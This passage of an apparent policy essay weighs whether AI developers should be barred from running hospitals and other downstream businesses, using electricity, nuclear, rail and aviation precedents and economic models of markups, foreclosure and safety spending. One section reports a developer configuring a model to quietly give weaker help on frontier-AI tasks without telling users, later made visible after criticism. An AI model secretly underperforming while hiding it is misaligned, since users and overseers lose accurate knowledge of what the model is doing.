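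Federal regulators first tried functional separation. In 1996 they ordered integrated companies to run generation and transmission as separate administrative units and to price transmission separately. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) reports that the companies still exploited their control of the grid. In 1999 the regulators therefore began pushing them to hand that control to independent system operators.

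These operators are non-profit organisations that run the grid without owning the wires. They approve the production schedules of the power stations in their region and adjust supply as demand changes. They have no power stations or household customers, so they have no commercial reason to favour anybody. Borenstein and Bushnell think that the creation of these operators may be the clearest success of the American reforms. Before then, poor coordination between neighbouring companies had prevented trades worth billions of dollars. Even several states that never seriously considered breaking up their electricity companies joined the operators.

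This success is evidence for giving an outside body control of a bottleneck without changing who owns it. In AI, such a body might decide which hospitals got a new model and when, while the developer kept both the model and its own hospitals. That would be harder than running a grid, because electricity is interchangeable, while a model that works well in one hospital may need months of adaptation in another.

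In 2009 the European Union gave its member states a choice of three models for separating transmission from generation and supply:

- Under ownership unbundling, a company that controls a power station or a retailer may not also control the grid.
- Under the independent system operator model, the integrated company still owns the wires, but an unrelated company runs them.
- Under the independent transmission operator model, the integrated company owns and runs the grid through a subsidiary, which must have its own staff and management and a compliance officer. The law also limits how freely managers can move between the subsidiary and the rest of the group.

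The independent transmission operator model combines functional separation with something like a ring-fence. The EU allowed the two weaker models only for grids that an integrated company already owned in 2009.

All three models place the boundary around the grid, which every power station has to use. The closest equivalent in AI is cloud computing, which Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate from the businesses that depend on it. A frontier model is a poorer match because several developers sell one. American states also separated power stations from local distribution. That boundary more closely resembles the one between a developer and a hospital, since one company produces an input and the other uses it to serve the public.

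### The companies that had to sell

Many American states wanted electricity companies to sell their power stations and keep only the local wires. New Hampshire and Connecticut required it. Other states offered to approve a merger or allow looser price regulation in return. In Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, companies apparently sold by choice, although Kwoka and colleagues doubt that any sale in those years was entirely free of regulatory pressure. By 2000, companies had sold about 300 power stations or moved them into subsidiaries outside the regulated business. Together, these stations had 22% of the country's generating capacity.

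Kwoka and colleagues studied how this affected the distribution businesses left behind, using data on 73 of them from 1994 to 2003. Of these, 28 had gone through a major sale. Those 28 generated 69% of the electricity they needed before the sales and 19% afterwards. The other 45 went from 70% to 61%.

The study scored each distributor's efficiency each year by comparing its costs with those of the best distributors with similar electricity sales, customer numbers and length of wire. The average score was 0.69, which means that a distributor with that score spent $100 million on a job the best could do for $69 million.

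The sales made no significant difference to the efficiency of the 28 distributors as a group. But Kwoka and colleagues also looked separately at the eight that had sold under a state mandate, and found that their efficiency barely changed in the first year and then fell by an average of 0.148 points, or about 20%. For a distributor with an average score, that drop would raise the cost of the same $69 million job from $100 million to about $127 million. The 20 distributors that had sold by choice or as part of a bargain lost no efficiency.

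The sample of eight companies is small, and the estimated loss depends on the method. When the study compared all 73 distributors at once and counted the transition year, the loss from a mandated sale was only about 4%, not clearly distinguishable from chance. The companies that sold willingly may also have had the least to lose from selling.

A split could plausibly raise costs, because an integrated company can schedule repairs to its power stations and wires together, plan investments in both, and pass information between them quickly. A split may also add the haggling over gaps in contracts that Williamson described. But a company that owns only wires may pay more attention to them. Pollitt's later study with Triebs, *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures* (2015), was more favorable to separation. They tried to distinguish the effect of splitting a company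 from the effect of exposing it to competition, and found that the split generally mattered much more and had a positive effect in most versions of their analysis.

So the American evidence does not settle whether splitting an electricity company makes it less efficient. The gap between willing and unwilling sellers is still a warning for AI. A developer that found hospitals a distraction would probably sell them voluntarily, so a ban would mainly affect developers that believed, in some cases correctly, that their ownership made the hospitals run better.

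A forced sale can also be expensive for the public. Many American power stations had cost more to build than they would be worth in a competitive market, and the companies argued that regulators had approved the spending. Most states promised to cover the whole loss, and the others nearly all of it, generally through charges on customers' bills. Borenstein and Bushnell note the irony that many customers had supported the reforms to avoid paying for those same power stations.

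### Power stations under new owners

Power stations seem to have run better after the reforms, but separation may not have been the reason. Kwoka and colleagues describe a 2005 finding by Bushnell and Wolfram that power stations used fuel about 2% more efficiently after they were sold. Stations that stayed with their old owners improved by essentially the same amount if regulators rewarded them for good performance. Bushnell and Wolfram concluded that incentives, not ownership, had made the difference. A 2007 study by Fabrizio and others found that spending on labour and other non-fuel items fell by 3 to 5% in states that were restructuring, but before the stations were sold.

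The largest gain was in nuclear power. Beginning in the late 1990s, independent companies bought almost half of the 103 US reactors from regulated utilities. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that operating performance rose by 10%. Most of the gain came from shorter shutdowns for refuelling or repairs. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) found a similar increase in output using more years of data.

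The new owners had a strong reason to keep their reactors running. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers even if its reactor stood idle longer than necessary, but an independent owner lost the income. According to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker, 2011), each extra hour of operation earned a typical nuclear plant about $120,000 in profit, so a repair that ran ten days too long would cost its owner almost $29 million.

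A sale therefore changed at least three things at once. It separated the reactor from the local wires, exposed it to market prices, and often moved it into a company that ran several other reactors. By the time of Davis and Wolfram's study, three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. Their 10% estimate measures the combined effect of these changes, and the profit motive alone could account for much of it.

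India offers a better test because some states moved the management of their coal-fired power stations out of the main utility and into autonomous companies that the state still owned. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes a 2015 study by Malik and others, which found that unplanned outages at these stations fell by 25% and that they were available to run 10% more of the time. Private ownership cannot explain that improvement, though giving managers more freedom might have helped even within the old utility.

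### Were the reactors less safe?

When American utilities began selling reactors, some policymakers feared that profit-seeking companies would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that regulated utilities kept.

Disasters are too rare to count, so the study used smaller events that are probably related to the risk of one. These included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and the radiation that workers received. Hausman reports that all of these fell at the reactors that were sold, even though those reactors were producing more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because even small incidents are uncommon.

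Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later challenged part of this finding. When they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, the effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales do not seem to have made reactors noticeably less safe, as policymakers had feared they would. It is much less certain that the sales made reactors safer.

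Hausman suggests that safety held up because accidents were expensive for the new owners. An unsafe reactor has to shut down, and then it earns nothing. But this depends on a regulator strong enough to close a plant it considers unsafe. Hausman also warns that an owner might skip repairs if the plant was about to close permanently, and that owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe because the law limits their liability.

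A hospital has weaker incentives to prevent failures. If its AI alarm misses a case of sepsis, the hospital stays open and may even be paid for the longer treatment. No regulator monitors such alarms as closely as the American nuclear regulator monitors reactors. Selling a hospital to an independent company would therefore not create the pressure that may have protected the reactors, unless someone made missed cases costly for the new owner.

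Another, more basic difference between the reactor sales and a ban on developers running hospitals is that the reactors' makers and operators were already separate. General Electric and Westinghouse had built many of the reactors, and utilities had operated them. The sales changed only the operator. The evidence does show that a hazardous operation can pass to a new company without an obvious loss of safety, which is relevant to a developer that has to sell a hospital.

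### What customers paid

MacKay and Mercadal (2022) found in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* that the savings from more efficient power stations did not reach customers. Using data on electricity sales from 1994 to 2016, they compared companies in deregulated states with companies that used similar kinds of power station in other states. Costs fell modestly in the deregulated states, but prices rose. The markup, meaning the gap between the retail price and the cost of generating a little more electricity, grew by $15 per megawatt-hour between 2000 and 2016. That increase was 19% of the 1999 price, or $150 a year for a household that used 10 megawatt-hours annually.

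More than 60% of the increase came from the wholesale market, where power stations sell to retailers. MacKay and Mercadal attribute it mainly to market power. Usually only a few power stations can serve an area at any given moment, and new ones are slow and expensive to build. Markups rose more in states with less potential competition, which fits their explanation.

Borenstein and Bushnell blame fuel prices for much of the difference between states. A regulator sets prices according to a company's average costs, whereas a market price depends on the most expensive power station needed at the time, which often burns natural gas. When gas prices nearly tripled in the early 2000s, market prices therefore rose further than regulated ones. MacKay and Mercadal reply that gas became cheaper in the second half of their period, while the gap between prices and costs kept growing. California's unusually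 high prices also complicate the comparison. Bushnell has observed that the other restructured states look much more like the traditional ones once California is left out, according to Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*

MacKay and Mercadal define deregulation as market prices combined with some separation, so their 19% figure doesn't isolate the effect of separation. But separation can raise prices by itself. In 2008, Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia found that wholesale electricity markets were more competitive when the companies that owned power stations also had customers to supply.

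Suppose a company can generate 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour at a cost of $20 each, and the market price is $40. If it holds back 100 megawatt-hours, the shortage pushes the price up to $50. If the company only generates electricity, its profit would rise from $20,000 to $27,000. Now suppose it has also promised to supply households with 900 megawatt-hours at a fixed price. That leaves only 100 to sell at the market price. If it held those back, it would give up $4,000 in sales to save $2,000 in generating costs, so its profit would fall by $2,000.

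A long-term contract at a fixed price can have the same effect without common ownership. California's retailers had almost no such contracts in the summer of 2000, when wholesale prices rose sharply. The two largest could not pass the increase on, because the state had frozen the prices they charged customers. Pacific Gas & Electric went bankrupt and Southern California Edison nearly did. Borenstein and Bushnell blame weak competition, made worse by tight supply and the lack of contracts.

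A hospital that had to separate from its developer could protect itself from sudden price rises with a long contract. The danger of such rises is probably smaller than in electricity, because a developer can't create a shortage by switching off one data centre as easily as a generator can by switching off one power station. But long contracts can defeat the purpose of a separation rule. MacKay and Mercadal found that many utilities moved their power stations to sister companies and kept buying from them. This delayed real competition by many years. Doctors in Taiwan did something similar with neighbouring pharmacies.

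### Track and trains

Britain divided its state railway in the 1990s. A new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals in 1994, and the government sold it to investors two years later. Other companies won contracts to run passenger trains, which they leased from separate companies. Railtrack hired contractors to maintain most of the track.

On 17 October 2000 an express train from London to Leeds was travelling at about 115 miles per hour when a rail shattered beneath it near Hatfield. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. Repeated pressure from train wheels had filled the rail with fine cracks. Railtrack and its contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail was in poor condition, and a replacement was already at the site.

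The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had not properly managed the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had not properly managed Balfour Beatty. Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same state, so it imposed emergency speed limits at hundreds of places while it found out. This disrupted the railway for months, and the cost helped push the company into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2001. Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack, brought track maintenance back in-house.

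The fault in the Hatfield crash, which is often cited as an argument against separating track from trains, lay mainly between the track owner and its maintenance contractor. A company that ran both track and trains could have made the same mistake if it had contracted out the maintenance. Separation probably did make the rail cracks harder to understand, because they depend on both the wheels and the rails, and different companies were responsible for each.

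Train accidents kept becoming rarer over the long term after privatisation, as they had for decades under state ownership, so the accident was not part of a general decline in safety either. Much of the public nonetheless came to believe that privatisation had made trains dangerous, after four major crashes killed 49 people between 1997 and 2002. Accidents might have fallen faster in an undivided railway, but we can't establish that from the crashes alone.

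The boundary between track and trains resembles the one between the grid and power stations, because every train company has to use the same track. It is a poor match for the boundary between a model and a hospital, which is more like Railtrack's relationship with its contractor. A hospital that lets a developer's engineers maintain its sepsis alarm may gradually lose the ability to tell whether the alarm still works. This could happen under any ownership rule that allowed embedded engineers. A strict rule might make it more common, because hospitals that a developer could not own would have to hire the developer's engineers instead.

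Separation also creates work that an integrated railway can avoid. When a broken signal delays a train, the track company owes the train company compensation, so both employ people to work out who caused each delay. There is little of this work on a rural branch line with six trains a day, but on a crowded main line one late train can delay dozens of others belonging to several companies, and each delay is a possible dispute. If AI follows the same pattern, separation would create the least extra work where a model does a simple job that rarely changes, and the most where the developer and the hospital have to adjust to each other every week.

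Britain is now reuniting track and trains. The government has been taking passenger services into public ownership, and the Railways Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed combining them with Network Rail in one public body, Great British Railways. Freight companies and the remaining private passenger companies would still need to use its track. Some worry that the new body will give its own trains the best times, the problem that separation was supposed to solve.

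### Aircraft makers and airlines

The closest precedent for barring a developer from running a hospital is the American Air Mail Act of 1934. It split companies that made aircraft from companies that flew them.

In the early 1930s United Aircraft and Transport Corporation owned the aircraft maker Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and a group of airlines that became United Air Lines. In 1933 Boeing introduced the 247, a fast all-metal airliner, and reserved the first 60 for United. TWA, a rival airline, did not want to wait, so it asked another manufacturer, Douglas, for a better aircraft. Douglas built the DC-1, followed by the DC-2 and the very successful DC-3. Boeing sold only 75 Model 247s.

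This is a clear case of foreclosure, which the market overcame before the government stepped in. TWA escaped it because another company designed a competitive airliner within about a year. Hospitals can switch developers too, but they would have no comparable alternative if there were only one leading developer.

Congress was responding to a controversy over air mail contracts, not to the Boeing 247. A Senate committee had been investigating how the previous administration had divided the contracts among a few large aviation groups. President Roosevelt cancelled them in February 1934 and gave the work to army pilots, several of whom died in crashes over the following weeks. In June, the Air Mail Act returned the mail to private airlines on condition that they had no ties to aircraft manufacturers. United Aircraft and Transport split into three companies: Boeing, United Air Lines and United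 Aircraft, which kept Pratt & Whitney.

The law made separation from manufacturers a condition of getting a mail contract, rather than directly forbidding manufacturers to fly passengers. Few large airlines could afford to lose those contracts. A government could do the same in medicine by barring public health insurance from paying hospitals owned by AI developers. That would be simpler than defining which companies may practise medicine, but it would have little effect on clinics whose patients pay for themselves.

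It is hard to say whether the split made flying safer or cheaper, because aircraft improved quickly in the same years and Congress set up a new system of airline regulation in 1938. The later history at least shows that an industry can develop complicated and dangerous machines when some companies make them and others operate them. Airlines tell manufacturers what they need, and manufacturers train airline staff and send engineers to help with problems.

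But an airline takes much more control of an aircraft than a hospital usually takes of a model. After delivery, the airline's own pilots fly the aircraft, its mechanics can inspect it, and the manufacturer cannot alter it on its own. A developer that hosts a hospital's model can replace the model while the hospital is using it. To give a hospital the independence that United gained from Boeing, a separation rule would also have to give the hospital some say over when the model changes.

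## Effects on competition and access to models

Boeing gave its sister airline the first 60 of its new airliners and made other airlines wait. Common ownership can hurt customers by shutting out rivals in this way, but it can also help them by removing a layer of profit from the price. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how many companies compete at each stage.

### The double markup

Suppose one developer sells its model to one company that reads medical scans. The model costs the developer $20 per scan to run, and the company's only cost is what it pays the developer. Demand is P = 100 − Q, so customers buy 20 scans at $80 and 40 at $60.

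If the scanning company pays the developer w per scan, its profit is (100 − Q − w)Q, which is largest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The developer expects this, so it sets a wholesale price of $60, which maximises its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The scanning company then charges $80 and sells 20 scans. The developer makes $800 and the scanning company $400.

If the two companies merge, the combined company sets its price based on the real cost of $20 per scan instead of the wholesale price of $60. It charges $60, sells 40 scans and makes a profit of $1,600, which is $400 more than the two companies made separately. Customers get twice as many scans at a lower price.

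But competition can lower the price just as much without a merger. If two identical scanning companies compete on price, they undercut each other until the final price equals the wholesale price. The developer still charges $60, so customers pay $60 and buy 40 scans. If competition between developers instead pushed the wholesale price down to $20, even a lone scanning company would charge $60. The double markup is therefore a good argument for integration only where competition is weak at both stages, as in a town with one hospital in a country with one good model.

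A better contract can also remove the double markup. The developer could charge $20 per scan plus a fixed fee, and the scanning company would again choose a final price of $60. Developers often charge by use instead. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing raised customers' bills and led firms such as Uber to cap their employees' use. Higher bills don't show how far the price exceeds Anthropic's costs, so they can't be used to measure the double markup. Patients also might not see the saving from a merger, especially where an insurer or the state sets the price of care.

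### When shutting out rivals pays

Against this gain stands the risk that the owner will starve its rivals (foreclosure). A developer that owned a hospital could put other hospitals at a disadvantage in several ways:

- It could refuse to sell them the model.
- It could sell them each new version six months late.
- It could charge them so much that they lost money on every patient.
- It could sell them a weaker version, or slower answers at busy times.
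- It could use what it learned from their data to improve its own hospital.

The scanning example also gives a reason to doubt that a developer would buy one scanning company and cut off the other. The developer already makes $1,600 when the two companies compete, and it would still make at most $1,600 afterward. Defenders of vertical mergers have long argued that a monopolist can collect its profit only once.

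That argument assumes the developer has no competitors and never will. A developer with competitors can't collect all the profit through the wholesale price, so it may want the customers themselves. Suppose it earns $2 on each scan that an independent clinic performs and $10 on each scan at its own clinic. If it cuts off the independent clinic, and that clinic performs 100 fewer scans as a result, the developer loses $200. The refusal is profitable if more than 20 of those patients come to its own clinic. Few will come if the independent clinic can quickly switch to another model, or in an emergency, because a patient with sepsis goes to the nearest hospital. Banks and drug companies are more exposed to being cut off, since a borrower, for example, can apply elsewhere in minutes.

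A developer may also fear that a customer will become a rival. 龙 reports in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* that two companies, Harvey, which makes legal software, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have begun training their own models so that they depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Suppliers that became competitors

Much of the 2026 coverage of this subject is based on two reports by the technology news site The Information, so it does not independently confirm them. The first, *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, came out on 11 June. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), it listed 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic, starting with the programming assistant Claude Code in February 2025 and reaching finance, law and small business by May 2026. Anthropic used to warn customers before it launched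 a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does.

The best-documented dispute is over design software. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* describes how Anthropic asked Figma and Canva to be partners for its tool Claude Design, then added so many features just before release that the tool competed with them directly. Figma pulled out, and Anthropic's chief product officer left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive said Anthropic was "not consistently candid". Anthropic's Claude Code also overtook Cursor, which was a paying customer of Anthropic, in revenue.

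This is rough treatment of partners, but it isn't foreclosure, because these accounts do not describe Anthropic refusing to sell Figma or Cursor a model. Design software buyers may also gain from having another choice. Some of the most vocal critics have money at stake. Martin Casado, an investor who predicted in April that only developers would keep access to the most powerful models, sits on Cursor's board. BetaKit's *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (2026) points out that three other prominent critics, including Palantir's Alex Karp, have interests in Anthropic's competitors. It also puts Anthropic's share of the business market at 41%, which is large but leaves customers with other suppliers.

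Customers also worry about their data. Semafor reports that some see forward deployed engineers as scouts who learn how a bank or manufacturer works and take that knowledge back to the AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they will not use their position to take customers' businesses, and Semafor points to their terms for business customers. Such terms can control what happens to files more easily than they can control what an engineer remembers after a year inside a bank.

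Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, said that the company was not trying to replace whole markets, and that Claude Code had not killed Cursor or Replit, a similar company. So far most of the conflict has been over software, but Semafor asks what would stop a developer from opening its own law or design firm. The answer may depend on whether the developer can earn more by helping such firms or by replacing them.

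### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Supplying a weaker version of a model is the hardest kind of foreclosure for a customer to spot, and in June 2026 Anthropic showed that a developer can do it secretly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. In the original card, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would be less effective at helping people build frontier models, for instance at designing training infrastructure or AI chips. Anthropic would not tell users when this happened. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

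Researchers objected at once. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. In its apps, a request that triggers the limits now goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason.

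In the revised card, Anthropic says it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the restriction legitimate, even if partly commercial in motive, but thinks hiding it was a serious mistake.

The safety argument supports a limit that customers can see, since an open refusal also slows a reckless developer. Secrecy might have made the limit harder to evade, but it also stopped honest customers from complaining or buying elsewhere. Separating developers from hospitals would not have prevented this, because the limits were aimed at rival developers. The episode still matters for hospitals because a developer that can secretly weaken its answers about chip design could also weaken its answers to a competing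 hospital's questions about sepsis. Outsiders found out about the limits only because Anthropic had put them in writing.

### Stronger models for the developer's own products

The Information's second report, from 17 August, covered a more direct form of unequal access. According to 龙's account, Anthropic and OpenAI may weaken a model on certain tasks before selling it to outsiders, as Anthropic did with Fable on cybersecurity tasks, but need not do so when they use the model in their own products.

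One example is Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans software for weaknesses and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's September system card. An independent company that wanted to build a competing scanner would ordinarily have to use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos but extra safeguards that block dangerous work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic was planning to let approved companies use Mythos for cybersecurity "in the near future", so its own product had a head start of unknown length.

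Keeping a dangerous model inside a narrow product can be safer than selling access to it. Someone with unrestricted access to Mythos could use it to break into a hospital's computers. Claude Security gives customers a list of weaknesses and proposed repairs for a person to review, which is much harder to misuse. The companies are also not always free to choose how they release their models. 龙 writes that the Trump administration pressed both of them to release some models in stages and approve customers one at a time.

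Biology raises the same issue closer to a high-stakes setting. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons faster, so it restricted advanced biology work in Fable and set up a programme to vet researchers who wanted fuller access. The precaution is sensible, but Anthropic now develops drugs too, so it decides which of its competitors' scientists may use the less restricted version. Neither the system cards nor these reports describe Anthropic turning down a drug company for commercial reasons. However, outsiders would have trouble telling a commercial refusal from a cautious one, because Anthropic knows the most about the danger.

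Ownership separation would remove the commercial motive. Functional separation might be enough if staff with no stake in the drug programmes decided who got access, and if Anthropic's own scientists had to pass the same vetting as outside applicants. An outside body could also hear appeals, much as independent operators now decide who uses the American electricity grid.

Developers have strong reasons not to restrict access to their models too much. Selling access still brings in a core part of their revenue, and 龙 expects that a market leader that kept its best models from competitors would face a major antitrust investigation.

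### When a merger helps users

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised in November 2026) uses a two-period mathematical model to work out when a merger between a developer and a deployer benefits the service's users. In the first period, the only developer, the incumbent, sets a fee per unit of use and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools it provides for adapting its model. The deployer then decides how much adaptation work to do. In the second period, a new developer, the entrant, offers another model, and the deployer picks one of the two.

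More adaptation work, Q, makes the service better and increases its use by the same amount. In the first period the work costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant and η₁ is the incumbent's openness. In the second period the cost depends on the choice of model:

- With the incumbent's model it is cQ₂²/[(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)].
- With the entrant's model it is cQ₂²/[(1 + η₁)(1 + η₃)], where η₃ is the entrant's openness.

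The number k measures how much cheaper the incumbent's model becomes to adapt once the deployer has experience with it. It is high for a hospital that has built its nurses' routines around one model and low for one that only uses a model to summarise letters. The incumbent's early openness, η₁, makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt too, because the deployer can reuse published tools.

In the second period, both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁. When k is low, the incumbent publishes everything, charges a high early fee and lets the deployer leave. When k is higher, it holds back some information to keep the deployer, and when k is higher still, it also lowers its early fee.

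A merger removes the fee between the companies, which makes adaptation more profitable, but it also ties the deployer to the incumbent's model even if the entrant's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues prove that the merger raises the two companies' joint profit, users' benefit and total welfare when k is high enough, but can lower all three when k is low. The threshold is different for each. The table applies their formulas to the numbers from one of their examples, in which each unit of use earns the deployer 5, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and the maximum openness is 1.5.

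| Value of k | Outcome | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Joint profit | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| 0.15 | Users' benefit | 103.8 | 92.8 |
| 0.15 | Total welfare, including the entrant's profit | 154.2 | 138.7 |
| 0.25 | Joint profit | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| 0.25 | Users' benefit | 95.9 | 147.8 |
| 0.25 | Total welfare, including the entrant's profit | 145.4 | 203.4 |

With k at 0.25, the deployer would have stayed with the incumbent anyway, so being tied to it doesn't harm users, and they gain from the extra adaptation. With k at 0.15, users lose a better option, but the companies would still want to merge because their joint profit rises. A government therefore can't assume that a merger is good for patients just because both companies want it.

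These results depend on strong assumptions: all the models are equally capable, the entrant always arrives, and the merged company must use its own model for everything. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the merged company use the entrant's model for some of its work. It does so when that is more profitable, and total welfare is higher than when it must use only its own model. This favours a milder rule than separation, under which a developer could own a hospital but could not make the hospital use the developer's model.

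The analysis also includes only one deployer, so there are no rival hospitals that the merged company could deny access to its models. It covers the danger that a merger shuts out other developers, but not the danger that it shuts out other deployers, which worries most advocates of separation.

Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to publish everything can reduce early adaptation, even though the model is more open. A developer that had been charging a low early fee to win a customer's loyalty may raise it after deciding that the customer will leave anyway.

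### Who pays for safety

Cheaper and better services are of little use if companies spend too little on preventing accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem with one developer that supplies several competing firms. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then adds its own safety training and competes for customers. When the AI gives harmful advice, only the firm pays for the accident.

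The developer's safety work helps every firm, but the developer collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $5 million of extra training would save five hospitals $2 million each, and the developer could capture 40% of the savings through higher fees. It would get back $4 million, so it would not do the training, although the hospitals would save $10 million. If it owned one of the hospitals, it would keep that hospital's full $2 million and 40% of the other $8 million, for a total of $5.2 million, and the training would be slightly profitable.

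Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A developer that bought all five hospitals would end that competition. Tsoy doesn't analyse mergers, but the results imply that a merger could raise the developer's spending on safety and lower the hospitals', with an uncertain effect on the total. Fiercer competition doesn't always increase safety, because it can leave firms with too little profit to make spending on safety worthwhile.

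Tsoy finds that firms may even spend more than is best for welfare. This happens if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of firms and γ is the similarity of their products on a scale from 0 to 1. Five firms whose products have a similarity of 0.6 just meet the condition. But this measure of welfare counts profits and what customers gain from the product, and does not directly count the harm that accidents do to customers. In a hospital, that harm includes patients' deaths, so the finding is no reason to think that hospitals would spend too much.

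The developer invests more in safety when it sells the model at cost plus a fixed subscription than when it adds a margin to every use. The same kind of contract removes the double markup, so a government could encourage it without changing ownership. A minimum safety standard also raises investment, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes that the government enforces such a standard perfectly and excludes catastrophic accidents from the analysis.

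### Entry, investment and rivalry between countries

A separation rule would encourage some new companies and block others. It might shrink the "kill zone" that deters investors, at least for start-ups that want to run clinics themselves, but it would also prevent developers from entering as competitors. If the rule worked in both directions, it would also stop deployers from training frontier models. Harvey and Cursor are protecting themselves by moving upstream into model development, and a bank or hospital group that did the same at the frontier would break such a rule.

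*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that companies that build applications do well when models are cheap and interchangeable, and do badly when they depend on a few suppliers or when large technology companies enter their markets. It recommends measures that would help in most futures, such as requiring systems to work together and making it cheaper to switch cloud providers. Easier switching would also weaken a developer's power over an independent hospital, whether or not the developer owned a hospital. A market crash could undo some of this. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

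The effect on training depends on where developers expect to earn their money. In the scanning example, the developer makes $800 if it sells to a single independent company and $1,600 if it runs the service itself. If a model for that market cost $1,000 to train, nobody would train it under a ban on running the service. If two scanning companies competed on price, the developer would make $1,600 either way, so the ban would not discourage training.

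Training frontier models is very expensive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) summarises the company's share prospectus, which shows $141 billion raised and about $800 billion committed to buying computing power. A ban on running hospitals or banks would barely reduce what Anthropic earns now, but it might matter more to investors who expect large profits from such businesses later. Gahntz thinks the valuations of frontier developers make sense in only one of his four futures, in which models stay distinct and very expensive to build. If he is right, even a limited ban could make some investors more cautious, though nobody has measured by how much.

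Supporters of integration can also argue that a ban in one country would help developers elsewhere. If only the United States had a ban, a Chinese developer could learn from running hospitals at home while American developers could not. This concern is stronger if that experience improves models a great deal, and weaker if independent hospitals are willing to share their results. Restricting access to models could also push customers towards foreign ones. Semafor reports that open models, many of them Chinese, are quickly catching up at a fraction of the cost, and that companies can run them on their own machines without sending data back to a developer. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, China's DeepSeek doubled its share of use in six months.

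Equal access also conflicts with national security. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the limits on Fable as a response to rivals, especially in China. A law that made developers sell to every customer on the same terms would need exceptions for such cases, which a developer could try to use against ordinary competitors. Governments can cut off customers too. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, two weeks after the Trump administration put export controls on its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A hospital abroad that relied on Fable would have needed a second supplier during those weeks, whoever owned the hospital.

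## Who answers for harm

A patient injured by a hospital's AI needs someone to stop the mistake, correct it and pay for the damage. Supporters of integration point out that if the developer and the hospital are separate, they can blame each other. But the patient can also sue either of them, and the hospital may help prove that the developer was at fault.

### One missed case of sepsis

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical failure involving a hospital, the vendor of its electronic patient records, the developer of a sepsis alarm, and a second developer whose model transcribes what doctors dictate. The second developer releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. A doctor might say "rigors", violent shivering that can be a sign of sepsis, and the model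 might type another word. The mistake goes into the patient's record, the alarm uses it to rate the patient as low-risk, and the antibiotics come too late.

If the four are separate, none of them can easily see what happened. The hospital sees a few patients who became very ill without a warning. The alarm's developer sees its product getting worse at some hospitals, but may not know that the dictation model exists. The dictation developer sees that its average accuracy has improved. The records vendor has the best chance of noticing that the trouble began with the update, because it deals with all the others. But it mainly wants to avoid liability for their failures.

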